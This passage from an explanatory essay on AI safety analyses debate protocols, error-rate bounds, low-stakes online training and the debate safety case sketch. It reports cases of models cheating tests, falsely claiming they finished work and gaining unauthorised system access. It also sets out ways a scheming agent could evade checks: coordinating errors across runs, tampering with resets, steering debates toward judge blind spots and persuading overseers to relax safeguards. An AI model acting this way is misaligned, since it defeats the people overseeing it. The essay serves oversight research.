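With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρ^(d+1) is 256, so the shortfall α must be below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004.

| Term | Where it comes from | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 2ε | Questions on which an honest prover may not earn its reward | 2% |
| ηρ^(d+1) | The small advantage a prover may keep because the estimates are imperfect | 1% |
| 2αρ^(d+1) | A shortfall of up to α for each of the two debaters | Less than 2% |

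The total is just under 5%. If μ covers 10 million equally likely questions, the theorem gives no guarantee for nearly 500,000 of them, possibly including every question about the payment library.

The theorem's conditions are much stricter than its conclusion. A question on which the honest prover fails could reduce its reward by about 1, cancelling the 1/256 it earns on each of roughly 256 other questions. Such failures must therefore be very rare. In the example, the honest prover must be able to make a stable argument on all but about 780 of the 10 million questions.

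The limit on α also falls quickly as debates get deeper. With five levels of subclaims instead of three, α must be below about 0.0000024, and with ten levels it must be below 0.0000000024. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with ordinary recursive debate, where an estimator that picks among q subclaims at random might need q^d debates to catch one flaw. Their protocol is more efficient when ρ is much smaller than q.

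Some arguments do not allow a small ρ. Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem, commented on the Brown-Cohen and Irving post that the original definition of stability excluded arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs in which every step must be right. The corrected definition can include them, because an argument with q subclaims is always stable with ρ = q, but the honest reward becomes very small. For a proof of 1,024 steps that the prover repeatedly splits in half, ρ is 2 and d is 10. The honest reward is then 1/2,048, and with ε = 0.01 the shortfall must be below about 0.000005.

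Even with perfect training (α = 0), the limit on false answers in the example is still 3%, because the other two terms remain. To protect all 10 million questions, a developer would need 5ε to be at most one in 10 million. The shortfall α would then have to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The theorem's allowance for the estimator's size, which grows in proportion to 1/η², would be about 250 billion times as large as in the example.

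### Why soundness holds only on average

Soundness is an average-case guarantee because of how the proof constructs the estimator. An efficient estimator cannot work out the truth of every hard subclaim, so the proof constructs one that outputs probabilities the prover cannot tell apart from the truth.

It does this with tests, which are functions that the prover could compute with little extra work. Each test takes a question, the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth to within δ if, for every test, the average result on the correct answers differs by less than δ from the average result on answers drawn at random from those probabilities. Both averages are over the distribution of questions that reach that stage of the debate, which μ and the two debaters'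 policies determine.

In the pull-request example, the estimator gives each module a 90% chance of being free of the bug. This is wrong about every individual module, since each one either contains the bug or doesn't. But the modules the prover picks contain the bug one time in ten, as the estimate implies, so the prover cannot gain from these errors on average.

The proof starts with an estimator that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If some test can tell the estimator's probabilities apart from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates, and repeats this until no test can tell them apart. A standard result about online gradient descent, an optimisation method that makes small corrections one after another, limits the number of adjustments, so the final estimator is not too large.

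Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find one that performs about as well.

An error on a rare question has almost no effect on these averages. Changing the answers on a set of questions can change a test's average result by at most twice the mass of the set. In the worked example, the proof sets δ to η/(2d + 1), or about 0.0000056. The estimator's initial estimates could therefore be completely wrong on any 27 of the 10 million questions without any test detecting the errors. They can be wrong on many more if the prover cannot tell whether each estimate is too high or too low.

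Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their results hold "in an average-case rather than a worst-case sense". They do not prove that the judge can tell which debater is right on every question, and they describe the payoff as a random variable that is imperfectly correlated with correctness. A developer can use the prover's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded, but not to identify the questions on which the prover lies.

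They also believe that an average-case analysis is necessary, but they have not proved it and call formalising the idea an open question. The belief is plausible for debates that break claims into subclaims. If neither debater can find the bug, an efficient estimator cannot give the right probability for every module in every pull request, and matching the truth on average may be the best it can do. However, this does not show that every efficient protocol must have the same limitation. Doubly-efficient debate has a guarantee for every question, but it requires the full argument. A proof of necessity would have to show that no protocol can keep that guarantee while letting the debaters skip most of the argument.

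### A game that honesty wins and a policy trained on it

A policy trained on a game may be honest only on average, even when honesty wins that game on every question. In an appendix, the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats each question as a separate game, and the debater arguing for the correct answer has a winning strategy in every one. If the judge is consistent, the attacker is honest, and the payoffs are 1 and −1, then on every question the payoff for defending the correct answer is 2 higher than for defending a false one, the largest possible gap.

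Training, however, rewards the policy for its average result over all these games, so a shortfall of 0.001 still allows lies on 5,000 of 10 million questions, as in the previous section, or on 10,000 if the attacker has the same shortfall. Training may not have found the better policy that the theorem shows to exist.

Individual verdicts are also less reliable when the attacker plays less than optimally. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge checks only the step the attacker names. If the attacker names a sound step, the defender wins even if the next step is false. The soundness guarantee covers every possible defender, but only when the attacker plays honestly and finds the error. A verdict for the defender on question x is therefore good evidence only if the attacker plays well on x, but the attacker, like the defender, is rewarded in training only for its average result.

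Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to keep running the debate after training, without human judges. Users would trust the defender's answer unless the attacker pointed out a flaw. This would catch even a lie the defender had learned to tell, on any question where the attacker plays well. But an attacker with a shortfall of 0.001 can leave up to 5,000 questions unchallenged, and the defender's false answers to those questions would pass every time.

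Irving and colleagues describe one way an attacker could lose the ability to expose lies. Both debaters first learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they get no more practice at refuting lies and may forget how. One of them can then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

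The attacker also needs to know enough to recognise the lie. A reader of the Brown-Cohen and Irving post asked what would happen if the prover knew where a flaw was and the estimator didn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have access to the same heuristics. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may make arguments that the estimator cannot answer, so some guarantee that "B knows what A knows" is necessary, where A is the prover and B the estimator. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) questions whether it is realistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful, and develops proofs in which a single AI system has to convince the verifier without an opponent.

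## Which safety arguments can rest on a low error rate?

The theorem about prover-estimator debate limits the share of questions that a policy answers falsely, but does not identify which ones. A safety argument can rest on that share alone if the harm from false answers adds up regardless of which answers are false or when they occur. If ten false answers in a row can do more damage than ten scattered ones, the argument must also include a claim about how the errors are spread.

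### The low-stakes setting

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. Code review might qualify if each wrong verdict costs the company at most $100 to fix, but not if one wrong verdict could let through a change that destroys the company's records. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people, because nobody could correct them afterwards if they did.

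The formal version uses three quantities. The stake bound R (written ρ in the original post) is the largest loss one decision can cause if the system behaves well in every later decision. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on what it has just done. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to lose at most O(Rk√T) more than an aligned system would, where O means "up to a constant factor".

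Because √T grows more slowly than T, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If R = $100, k = 10 and the constant factor is 1, the limit on the total loss is $1 million after a million decisions and $10 million after 100 million, so the limit on the average falls from $1 to 10 cents. The limit is uninformative for the first k² decisions, or 100 in this example, because Rk√T is at least as large as RT, which is the most the system could lose anyway.

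### Why retraining replaces foresight

If developers train a system once and then release it, they have to anticipate the difficult questions it will meet. With online training they don't, because training continues while the system is in use, on the questions that actually arrive. Suppose the company switches to a new payment library that was absent from training. The policy may give wrong verdicts on it for a while, but the developers can hold debates about those verdicts and retrain the policy on the results. If the policy adapts after a few rounds of retraining, the total loss from the switch is at most a few times Rk.

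Christiano supports the √T goal by splitting the total loss into losses from single decisions. Imagine that an aligned system takes over from the actual one before the first decision, or only before the second, or only before the third. Each postponement by one decision costs at most R, and the costs of all the postponements add up to the whole difference between the aligned system and the actual one. Online training works directly on these individual losses. A standard result about stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, then limits their sum. (The post works this out only for k = 1 and expects longer delays to be much the same.)

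That result is proved only for convex losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano admits that for them "we can't easily prove a bound of this form". He still expects something similar to hold as long as training can find the aligned model easily. If gradient descent misses the best solution, he argues, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fairer comparison is with the best model that training can learn. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments showed otherwise, but in 2021 he knew of none that did.

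The argument also assumes a perfect training signal, one that measures without bias how much each decision helps or harms. Nobody has such a signal, partly because the right decision can depend on facts that become known only years later. Debate is meant to provide a substitute that is right most of the time.

A low-stakes setting can still be dangerous if the training signal is bad. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand the pieces, things can get steadily worse without any single decision doing much damage. Retraining doesn't help in that case, because it corrects only what the training signal marks as wrong.

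### What the remaining errors cost

Training by debate leaves some average error, which the sketch by Buhl and colleagues calls ε′. In a footnote they therefore suggest a bound with an extra term:

O(Rk√T + Rε′T).

The first term is the cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the errors that remain even when training has worked as intended. Each decision is wrong with probability ε′ on average, and a wrong decision costs up to R, so the second term grows with every decision. With R = $100, k = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and constant factors of 1, the two terms compare as follows.

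| Decisions (T) | Cost of learning, Rk√T | Cost of remaining errors, Rε′T | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10.10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | $1.10 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $10 million | $0.20 |
| 10 billion | $100 million | $1 billion | $0.11 |

The terms are equal when T = (k/ε′)², which is 100 million here. Beyond that point, the remaining errors cost more than learning does, and the total cost per decision never falls below Rε′, or 10 cents. A company that saves an hour of an engineer's time on each review would gladly pay that.

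The second term is the same however the errors are spread, because expected losses add up even when the errors depend on one another. The concentrated policy described earlier, which always gives the wrong verdict on the payment library, causes no more expected loss than a policy that makes the same number of mistakes at random, so an argument of this kind can rest on an error rate.

The argument needs R to limit the harm from a single decision in every situation the system can reach, including those created by its own earlier mistakes. Suppose nine false entries in a clinical dataset do no harm but a tenth ruins the trial. Once nine are in place, one more false entry would ruin the trial. R is then the loss of the whole trial, not a tenth of it, so the setting is no longer low-stakes in the formal sense.

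### The debate safety case sketch

Buhl and colleagues apply the low-stakes idea to an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy of the system, the oracle, answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other copy is an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, such as how a piece of software should decide what to cache, and let it work for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch argues in four steps that the agent will not cause an unacceptable outcome, for instance by sabotaging the research:

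1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate does not drift above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim needs evidence that the agent did not hold back in training. One idea is to freeze the defender's policy and train the attacker further. If the defender's reward hardly drops, the defender was probably not relying on an attacker that left good replies unexplored. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get such robust guarantees. When the UK AI Security Institute posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter doubted that it could be done in full generality. The commenter argued that if the agent happened to know a password that developers could check, a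 complete solution would have to make it reveal the password, and thought this almost as hard as aligning the system.

The second claim introduces the error rate, ε′, which the theorem about prover-estimator debate is meant to supply if the judges are good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They also point out that even better judges might accept an invalid argument if a debater defines the same term differently in two subclaims, because judges see only one subclaim at a time.

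Online training supports the third claim. A debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and developers retrain the agent every k steps.

The fourth claim is about the deployment. Since nobody knows where the judges fail, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could, as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it. They then try to make sure that a few such errors cannot do much:

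- The agent can affect the world only through the material that developers take out of the datacentre, unless it escapes.
- Online training removes the kinds of bad action that debate can catch.
- The questions exclude value judgements, to keep to areas where people should be less prone to systematic bias.
- The resets make it harder for the agent to carry a plan from one run to the next.
- A "checker" version of the model debates the finished paper n times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

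With these measures in place, sabotage should take at least Z bad actions, such as faking data or planting a bug. The agent must then be unable to take Z bad actions in one run.

All of this depends on people keeping to the design. In a reply on the forum version, a member of the team agreed that the fourth claim is "the weakest part" of the sketch, and said the sketch underemphasizes the chance that the set-up will not be upheld because the system persuades people to relax it or interferes with the online training. The team had treated this part as a stopgap because it hoped to move on to high-stakes settings.

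### From an error rate to fewer than Z bad actions

Buhl and colleagues propose supporting the last step by calculating the expected number of bad actions from the error rate, the number of actions and Z. If a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 10, the expected number of bad actions is 1, which is well below 10 but doesn't determine the chance of reaching 10.

If errors are independent, about one run in 10 million contains the ten bad actions needed to reach Z. At two runs a day, that happens once in roughly 13,000 years. Suppose instead that one run in ten contains ten bad actions and the other nine contain none. The average error rate is still 0.001, but the agent reaches Z every five days on average.

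Less extreme patterns also matter. Every row below has the same average error of 0.1%.

| How the errors fall | Runs with 10 or more bad actions |
|---|---|
| Independently, at 0.1% in every run | About 1 in 10 million |
| Independently, at 0.2% in half the runs, with none in the rest | About 1 in 44,000 |
| Independently, at 1% in one run in ten, with none in the rest | About 1 in 18 |
| Exactly ten in one run in ten, with none in the rest | 1 in 10 |
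| On every action in one run in 1,000, with none in the rest | 1 in 1,000 |

Doubling the error rate in half of the runs and setting it to zero in the rest makes ten bad actions about 200 times as likely. The fourth row is the worst case. With n actions in a run, the average number of bad actions is at most nε, and each run that reaches Z contributes at least Z of them, so the share of such runs is at most nε/Z, which is 1 in 10 here. To lower this limit to 1 in 10 million without assuming anything about how errors cluster, ε would have to be one in a billion.

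Buhl and colleagues say that the sketch's argument works only if the runs are isolated, since otherwise the bad actions needed for sabotage could accumulate from one run to the next. They note that the system might tamper with the resets. It might also coordinate across runs without communicating, because it can predict what it will do in other runs.

They make no such explicit assumption about actions within a run. For simplicity, they word the claim as if the agent erred in at most a fraction ε of cases. If that held in every run, a run of 1,000 actions could contain at most one bad action and the argument would succeed. But debate theory bounds only the average error rate, which allows some runs to be far worse than others. They also mention a version that uses a probability distribution for ε. This could describe good and bad runs separately, but developers would need evidence about how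 common the bad runs are, and an average error rate doesn't provide it.

Errors are also least likely to be independent in the case that most worries Buhl and colleagues, where a scheming system coordinates its errors and places them where judges cannot catch them. Even without scheming, errors can cluster because all the actions in a run serve the same research question. If the agent misreads a measurement early, many later steps may be wrong for the same reason.

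Some tasks are much more likely than others to produce dishonesty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites AI developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If an agent cheated 45% of the time on one task in 450 and never on the others, its average error rate would be only 0.1%. But if a research question turned out to have no workable answer, many such tasks could occur in the same run.

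Faster retraining would help with some clusters. If k is 1,000, the agent can finish an entire run before anyone corrects it, but if k is 5, developers can retrain it after the first five bad actions, before it reaches ten. This works only if the debates show that those actions are bad and one round of retraining is enough to stop them.

The resets have a similar limitation, because they erase the agent's work but restore the same weights. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, so the model under test can see that it is being tested. An agent with this habit could spoil the test in every run, even if the runs have no contact with each other. Three of the sketch's four authors also wrote this later paper, which argues that shared weights, data and training may make errors in AI research more correlated than those in human research.

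### Checking the same paper several times

The repeated debates about the final paper raise the same issue. If a false paper has a 1% chance of passing each debate, and the results of different debates are independent, the chance that it passes five debates is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. But the same 1% of false papers might pass every debate, perhaps because they use a statistical method whose weakness neither the attacker nor the judge understands. In that case, holding more debates doesn't lower the error rate below 1%.

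A checker could easily have both kinds of error. If 0.1% of false papers always pass and each of the others has a 0.9% chance of passing any given debate, about 1% of false papers pass the first debate. A second debate cuts this to roughly 0.11%, but further debates can't bring it below 0.1%. More than 90% of the false papers that pass two debates will pass every later one. Developers can find the random errors by looking for papers on which the verdicts disagree, but this won't reveal the false papers that always pass, because their verdicts look the same as those on sound papers.

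Requiring every debate to go well also means rejecting more sound papers. If a sound paper has a 2% chance of failing each debate, nearly 10% of sound papers will fail at least one of five debates.

The agent's false papers are also not a random sample of all possible false papers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. A blind spot that covers 1% of all possible false papers might then cover most of those the agent submits. Buhl and colleagues recognise that a saboteur would need a paper that is false in a way the reward signal very reliably misses, and would have to prepare it using only actions that don't look suspicious in the debates. They leave it to threat modelling, a structured study of what an attacker could do, to show that the agent can't do this.

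Developers could try to make the checks more independent by using different models as debaters or judges. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge (2026)* sets out the statistics of combining such checks. If N voters are each correct with probability p, and φ is the average correlation between their results, then the variance of the share of correct votes is

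p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)φ)/N.

When φ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. When φ is positive, it levels off at p(1 − p)φ. For example, with a correlation of φ = 0.2, the result from 1,000 voters varies about as much as the result from five independent ones.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

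A rule that requires every checker to agree, like the one in the sketch, stops more errors than a majority vote because a single dissenter can block an answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a false answer could have won unanimous support on at most 1.6%. But if 15 models were each wrong half the time, independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.003% of questions. These figures show how far shared errors can weaken a vote, but they don't predict how a checker would perform, because answering a legal question is a different task from judging a debate.

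Choosing models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate. If the second pattern continues, the errors of better checkers will overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found, across several preference datasets, that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Of the combinations tested, a mix of leading proprietary models and open-weight models provided the most independent information. The sketch's checker starts from a weaker position than any of these groups because one trained model conducts all n debates.

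Correlation can also affect the safety case as a whole. Buhl and colleagues hoped that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each had flaws. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if developers misjudge how the uncertainties in their evidence are correlated, the overall conclusion can be badly wrong even when every finding is right. They add that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no good way of combining correlated evidence.

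### What a mistake bound counts

A mistake bound is a guarantee from learning theory that needs no question distribution. It limits the total number of false answers over a sequence of questions, whatever the questions and their order. Lechner and colleagues prove such bounds for debate, with one question per round. The debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, but they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one.

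Lechner and colleagues define a number d, the debate learning dimension, for debaters that cooperate to learn the correct answers. It depends on this set of judges and is unrelated to the depth of a debate, also written d above. If every verdict is accurate, the best deterministic strategy makes at most d mistakes, however long the sequence is, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

This bound on mistakes is in one respect much stronger than an error rate. With d = 100 and R = $100, the mistakes can never cost more than $10,000 in total, whereas the term Rε′T keeps growing as T increases. If sabotage takes ten bad actions in a run, at most ten runs can contain that many. But the bound doesn't determine which runs those are, and they could be the first ten. The learner also doesn't find out when it has made a mistake, because it sees the judge's verdicts but never the correct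 answers.

An example from the proofs shows where the mistakes come from. Suppose the question in every round is whether a company made a certain payment, which any of 400 documents might prove. If the company paid, exactly one document proves it, and the judge says yes whenever either debater presents it. If the company did not pay, the judge always says no. Each debater can present one document per round, so the two go through all 400 in 200 rounds. They alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds because they don't yet know which is right. This produces 100 false answers, and they give none afterwards, so d is 100.

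Now suppose the judge overlooks the decisive document the first ten times it appears. After presenting every document ten times, the debaters still can't tell whether the company paid. They have to present each one an eleventh time, which takes 2,200 rounds in all and produces 1,100 false answers. No other strategy does much better. The proof shows that any strategy produces, on average, about 1,000 false answers in the first 4,000 rounds (25%), even though the judge is wrong in at most ten of them (0.25%).

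The example illustrates the earlier result that w wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to wd. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16wd mistakes on average for any set of judges with dimension d. Ordinary online learning is far less sensitive to wrong feedback. The learner sees a wrong answer after w questions and the correct answer after the rest, and a good strategy makes w mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly than w. Its error rate therefore approaches the rate of wrong labels, whereas in debate the error rate may stay many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

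The judge in the example repeatedly misses the same piece of evidence, which is the kind of systematic error that Buhl and colleagues do not expect training to average out. Real training differs from the example, partly because a neural network does not keep track of every judge that would fit the verdicts so far, and nobody has measured d for human judges. Still, a developer who found that judges were wrong in only 0.25% of debates could not infer that ε′ was small. Buhl and colleagues list how little systematic error would be "low enough" as an open problem for their second claim.

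## Which safety claims need honesty on every question?

An error rate can support a claim about many answers taken together. If a single false answer would defeat a claim, that claim needs stronger support. How much stronger depends on how serious a mistake would be and who chooses the questions.

| Safety claim | Guarantee it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most findings in a large body of AI research are right | Average-case honesty over the questions the research asks | Each false finding spoils only itself, so only their number matters |
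| A project succeeds although every step must be right | Errors that add up to very little over the steps of that project | One false answer anywhere ruins the result |
| One irreversible decision is right | Per-question honesty on that decision | Later decisions cannot make up for a mistake |
| "This code contains no sabotage" | For every sabotaged program, a very small chance that the policy calls it clean | One hidden flaw makes the claim false, and the saboteur chose where to hide it |
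| Answers stay honest when an adversary chooses the questions | Per-question honesty on everything the adversary can ask, with δ small compared with the number of attempts | The adversary can search for the worst question and keep asking it |

With ε = 1%, a collection of 1,000 research findings contains about ten false ones on average. That may be acceptable if the findings don't depend on one another. But if 200 of them rely on the same measurement, a mistake in it undermines all 200, and the collection becomes more like a project in which every step must be right.

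For such a project, the chance of at least one false step is at most the sum of e(x) over the steps. With 1,000 steps, that chance stays below 1% if the average error on those steps is below one in 100,000. A developer who runs many projects with steps drawn from μ could rely on an average-case bound that small, because at most 1% of the projects would contain a false step. But that 1% might include every project of a particular kind.

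When one mistake is enough to spoil a project, clustering mistakes reduces the number of spoiled projects, whereas it made sabotage more likely when the damage required ten bad actions in one run. With an average error rate of 0.1%, independent mistakes spoil about 63% of 1,000-step projects. If the same number of mistakes were concentrated in one of every 1,000 projects, they would spoil only 0.1% of projects.

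An overall error rate is especially misleading for sabotage. Suppose one pull request in 1,000 contains sabotage. A policy that always answers "no sabotage" has an average error of only 0.1% but misses every case. A false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon, while a missed backdoor may give an intruder control of the company's servers. The safety claim therefore needs a separate limit on missed sabotage that holds for each sabotaged program.

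The rate of serious single events also depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, all from cyber evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. These were harmful actions, not false answers, but a low error rate can hide a rare false answer in the same way.

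### When the questions change after training

Even a claim about many answers can fail if the questions asked in use differ from those in training. Write ν(x) for the probability of question x in use. Suppose that no question is more than κ times as likely in use as it was in training, so that ν(x) ≤ κμ(x) for every x. If the policy itself has not changed, then

Σ ν(x) · e(x) ≤ κ · Σ μ(x) · e(x) ≤ κε.

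With ε = 1%, the error rate in use is at most 20% when κ = 20, but the limit rises to 100% when κ = 100 and so gives no protection.

The concentrated policy, which is always wrong about the payment library, reaches both limits. If questions about that library rise from 1% of requests in training to 20% in use, the policy is wrong 20% of the time. If a team uses it only for the payment library, it is always wrong. The spread policy is wrong 1% of the time in both cases.

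If someone asks only one question x, κ is 1/μ(x) and the bound becomes ε/μ(x), which is the same weak limit on a single question as before. Irreversible decisions are a less extreme case. If they make up one in 10,000 training questions, κ is 10,000 for a claim about their error rate. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require ε to be at most one in a million, and even then the errors could all concern the same kind of irreversible decision.

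Developers cannot find κ by comparing how often each topic comes up in training and in use. Suppose database questions make up 2% of both, but questions about one migration tool rise from 0.01% of training to 1% of use. Then κ is at least 100. If people ask even one question that had no chance of appearing in training, no finite κ works.

A different bound is more useful when most questions are familiar and a few are entirely new. If 95% of the questions in use come from μ and nothing is known about the other 5%, the error rate is at most 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. This bound doesn't require a finite κ, but the policy could still be wrong on every new question.

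OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a practical example of changed conditions. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. It paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and improved the model's alignment and monitoring before restoring limited access. This remedy is possible in low-stakes settings, where developers can tolerate the failures that reveal the problem.

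### Who chooses the questions

Users seldom ask a random sample of questions. Suppose a company's automated tests settle 95% of pull requests and engineers send only the remaining 5% to the AI system. If all the system's errors lie in that 5%, an average error of 1% over all pull requests becomes 20% over those it reviews. The error rate rises because the engineers filter out the easy cases, even though nobody is trying to mislead the system.

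Choosing among the answers can cause a similar problem, even when the error rate is low on every question. If researchers ask whether each of 1,000 designs is safe, and only five are, a policy that errs 1% of the time on every question approves about five safe designs and ten unsafe ones. If the researchers then build one of the approved designs at random, it has about a two-thirds chance of being unsafe. The limit e(x) ≤ 1% still holds for each design, but it doesn't mean that only 1% of the approved designs are unsafe.

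An attacker can search for errors by trying random questions. At a 1% error rate per attempt, finding a false answer takes about 100 attempts on average, whether the policy is concentrated or spread, and 69 independent attempts give an even chance of finding at least one. Only the concentrated policy then repeats the false answer reliably, but one may be enough for the attacker. To keep the chance of any false answer below 1% over 10,000 attempts, δ would have to be about one in a million.

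Debaters also change the distribution of questions the judge sees, because μ determines only the opening question and they choose which subclaims to pursue. A debate with three levels and ten subclaims to choose from at each level has 1,000 possible endpoints. If the judge is wrong about a random 1% of such endpoints, more than 99.99% of debates contain at least one that the judge would get wrong. A debater that could recognise these endpoints and steer towards them could exploit the judge in almost every debate.

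### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

Developers might reasonably assume that judges are wrong on only a small share ε of questions, without knowing which ones. The assumption has to specify a distribution of questions. The two obvious candidates are the questions people ordinarily face and the questions trained debaters put to judges.

The questions debaters ask can differ greatly from those that arise in ordinary life. Debaters may settle on strange, rare questions, most of which may be among the small share that judges get wrong. Developers can observe what debaters ask but may know little about how well people answer such questions. For ordinary questions, developers may have better evidence of accuracy but no precise description of the distribution.

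Buhl and colleagues suggest designing debate protocols that let debaters block queries on which people are likely to be biased. In one version, the attacker has this power. It chooses a rule that marks judge questions with a total mass of at most ε as unreliable, and it may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any answer it likes. If the judge's real errors fit within this limit, an attacker with unlimited computing power can mark all of them, so the defender cannot win by exploiting them. The defender wins only if it has an argument that survives every possible set of errors within the limit.

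For example, let ε be 1%, and suppose the defender has three independent arguments that its code is correct. Each depends on a separate set of judge questions with mass 0.4%. The attacker can overturn two arguments but not all three, since that would take 1.2%. With only two arguments, the defender would lose even if the code were correct.

This uses an average-case assumption about judges to protect against the worst possible placement of their errors, but it may severely limit the defender. All the questions relevant to one pull request probably make up far less than 1% of a broad distribution, so an attacker that has seen the pull request can mark them all. The defender could then win only with claims that need no judge.

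This problem would be reduced if the attacker had to choose its rule before seeing the opening question. The attacker could still mark the judge's real errors, because these don't depend on the particular debate, but it could no longer use its whole allowance on one pull request. However, it would have to work out in advance where judges fail across the whole distribution.

The rule is also too large to write down. Developers could instead store a copy of the attacker near the start of the debate and query it afresh about whether to mark each question. They could then sample questions to check that it does not mark too many. But a copy made early in the debate may not have analyzed the questions that come up later. If the debaters have limited computing power, the attacker can mark only sets of errors that it can describe efficiently. The guarantee for unlimited debaters does not cover this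 case.

Choosing ε is difficult too, because many of the questions have no independent record of the right answers. Teams of experts with more time could recheck a sample of the judges' answers. Failing that, developers could increase ε until the debates stop being useful and then reduce it slightly. This would give them the largest error allowance that keeps the debates useful, but the judges' real error rate might still be higher.

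### The case for a worst-case standard

The Alignment Research Center adopted a worst-case standard in its 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report what it knows). Under this standard, the center rejects a training method if it finds even one plausible way the method could produce a dishonest system.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault with cameras. Developers train a component called a reporter to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using examples where people are confident of the answer. The reporter might learn to report what the system knows, or it might learn to report what a person would conclude from the footage. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the footage is accurate, but they give different answers if a thief has put a picture of the diamond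 in front of the camera.

More training does not separate these two reporters. They earn the same payoff on every question where people's conclusions are right, so both can have a shortfall of zero. A developer who relies on average performance must therefore make an assumption about which one training is likely to produce. A worst-case standard avoids that assumption and makes theoretical proposals easier to judge, because a single counterexample shows what has gone wrong, whereas people could argue for years about how often a method would fail.

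A system might also save its lies for important questions. Suppose that one training question in 10,000 is important enough to be worth lying about, and that the system can recognise these questions. With the payoff gap and shortfall from earlier examples, lying on all of them would use up only one-hundredth of the shortfall, so training cannot rule out this policy. This doesn't show that the policy is likely, and an honest system with a blind spot on important questions would cause the same loss of payoff.

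The main objection to the standard is that it may be impossible to meet. In a 2024 discussion of safety cases, Anthropic judged it "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system". It proposed a checkable argument instead, ideally one that limits the probability of catastrophe from training or deployment. Such a limit applies to the deployment as a whole. If 1,000 decisions could each cause a catastrophe, a developer who set the same limit for each would have to keep the risk per decision to at most one in 100,000 to hold the total below 1%. But the developer would not need to guarantee honesty on the millions of questions where a false answer does little harm.

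Another objection is that developers can sometimes change the setting more easily than they can perfect the system. If one decision could release a dangerous program, they can require a separate approval before it runs. The safety claim may then depend on whether the approval works, rather than on whether every answer is honest. This helps only if the approvers can catch the errors that matter and the system's earlier answers have not misled them.

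### Can average-case methods reach high-stakes settings?

Buhl and colleagues accept that their safety case sketch fails when a few actions can cause an unacceptable outcome. In that case, retraining after a mistake comes too late, and an agent that behaved well in training may behave differently in use. They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be low-stakes. They hope earlier systems can do essential alignment research under careful conditions, before anyone has to rely on the later ones.

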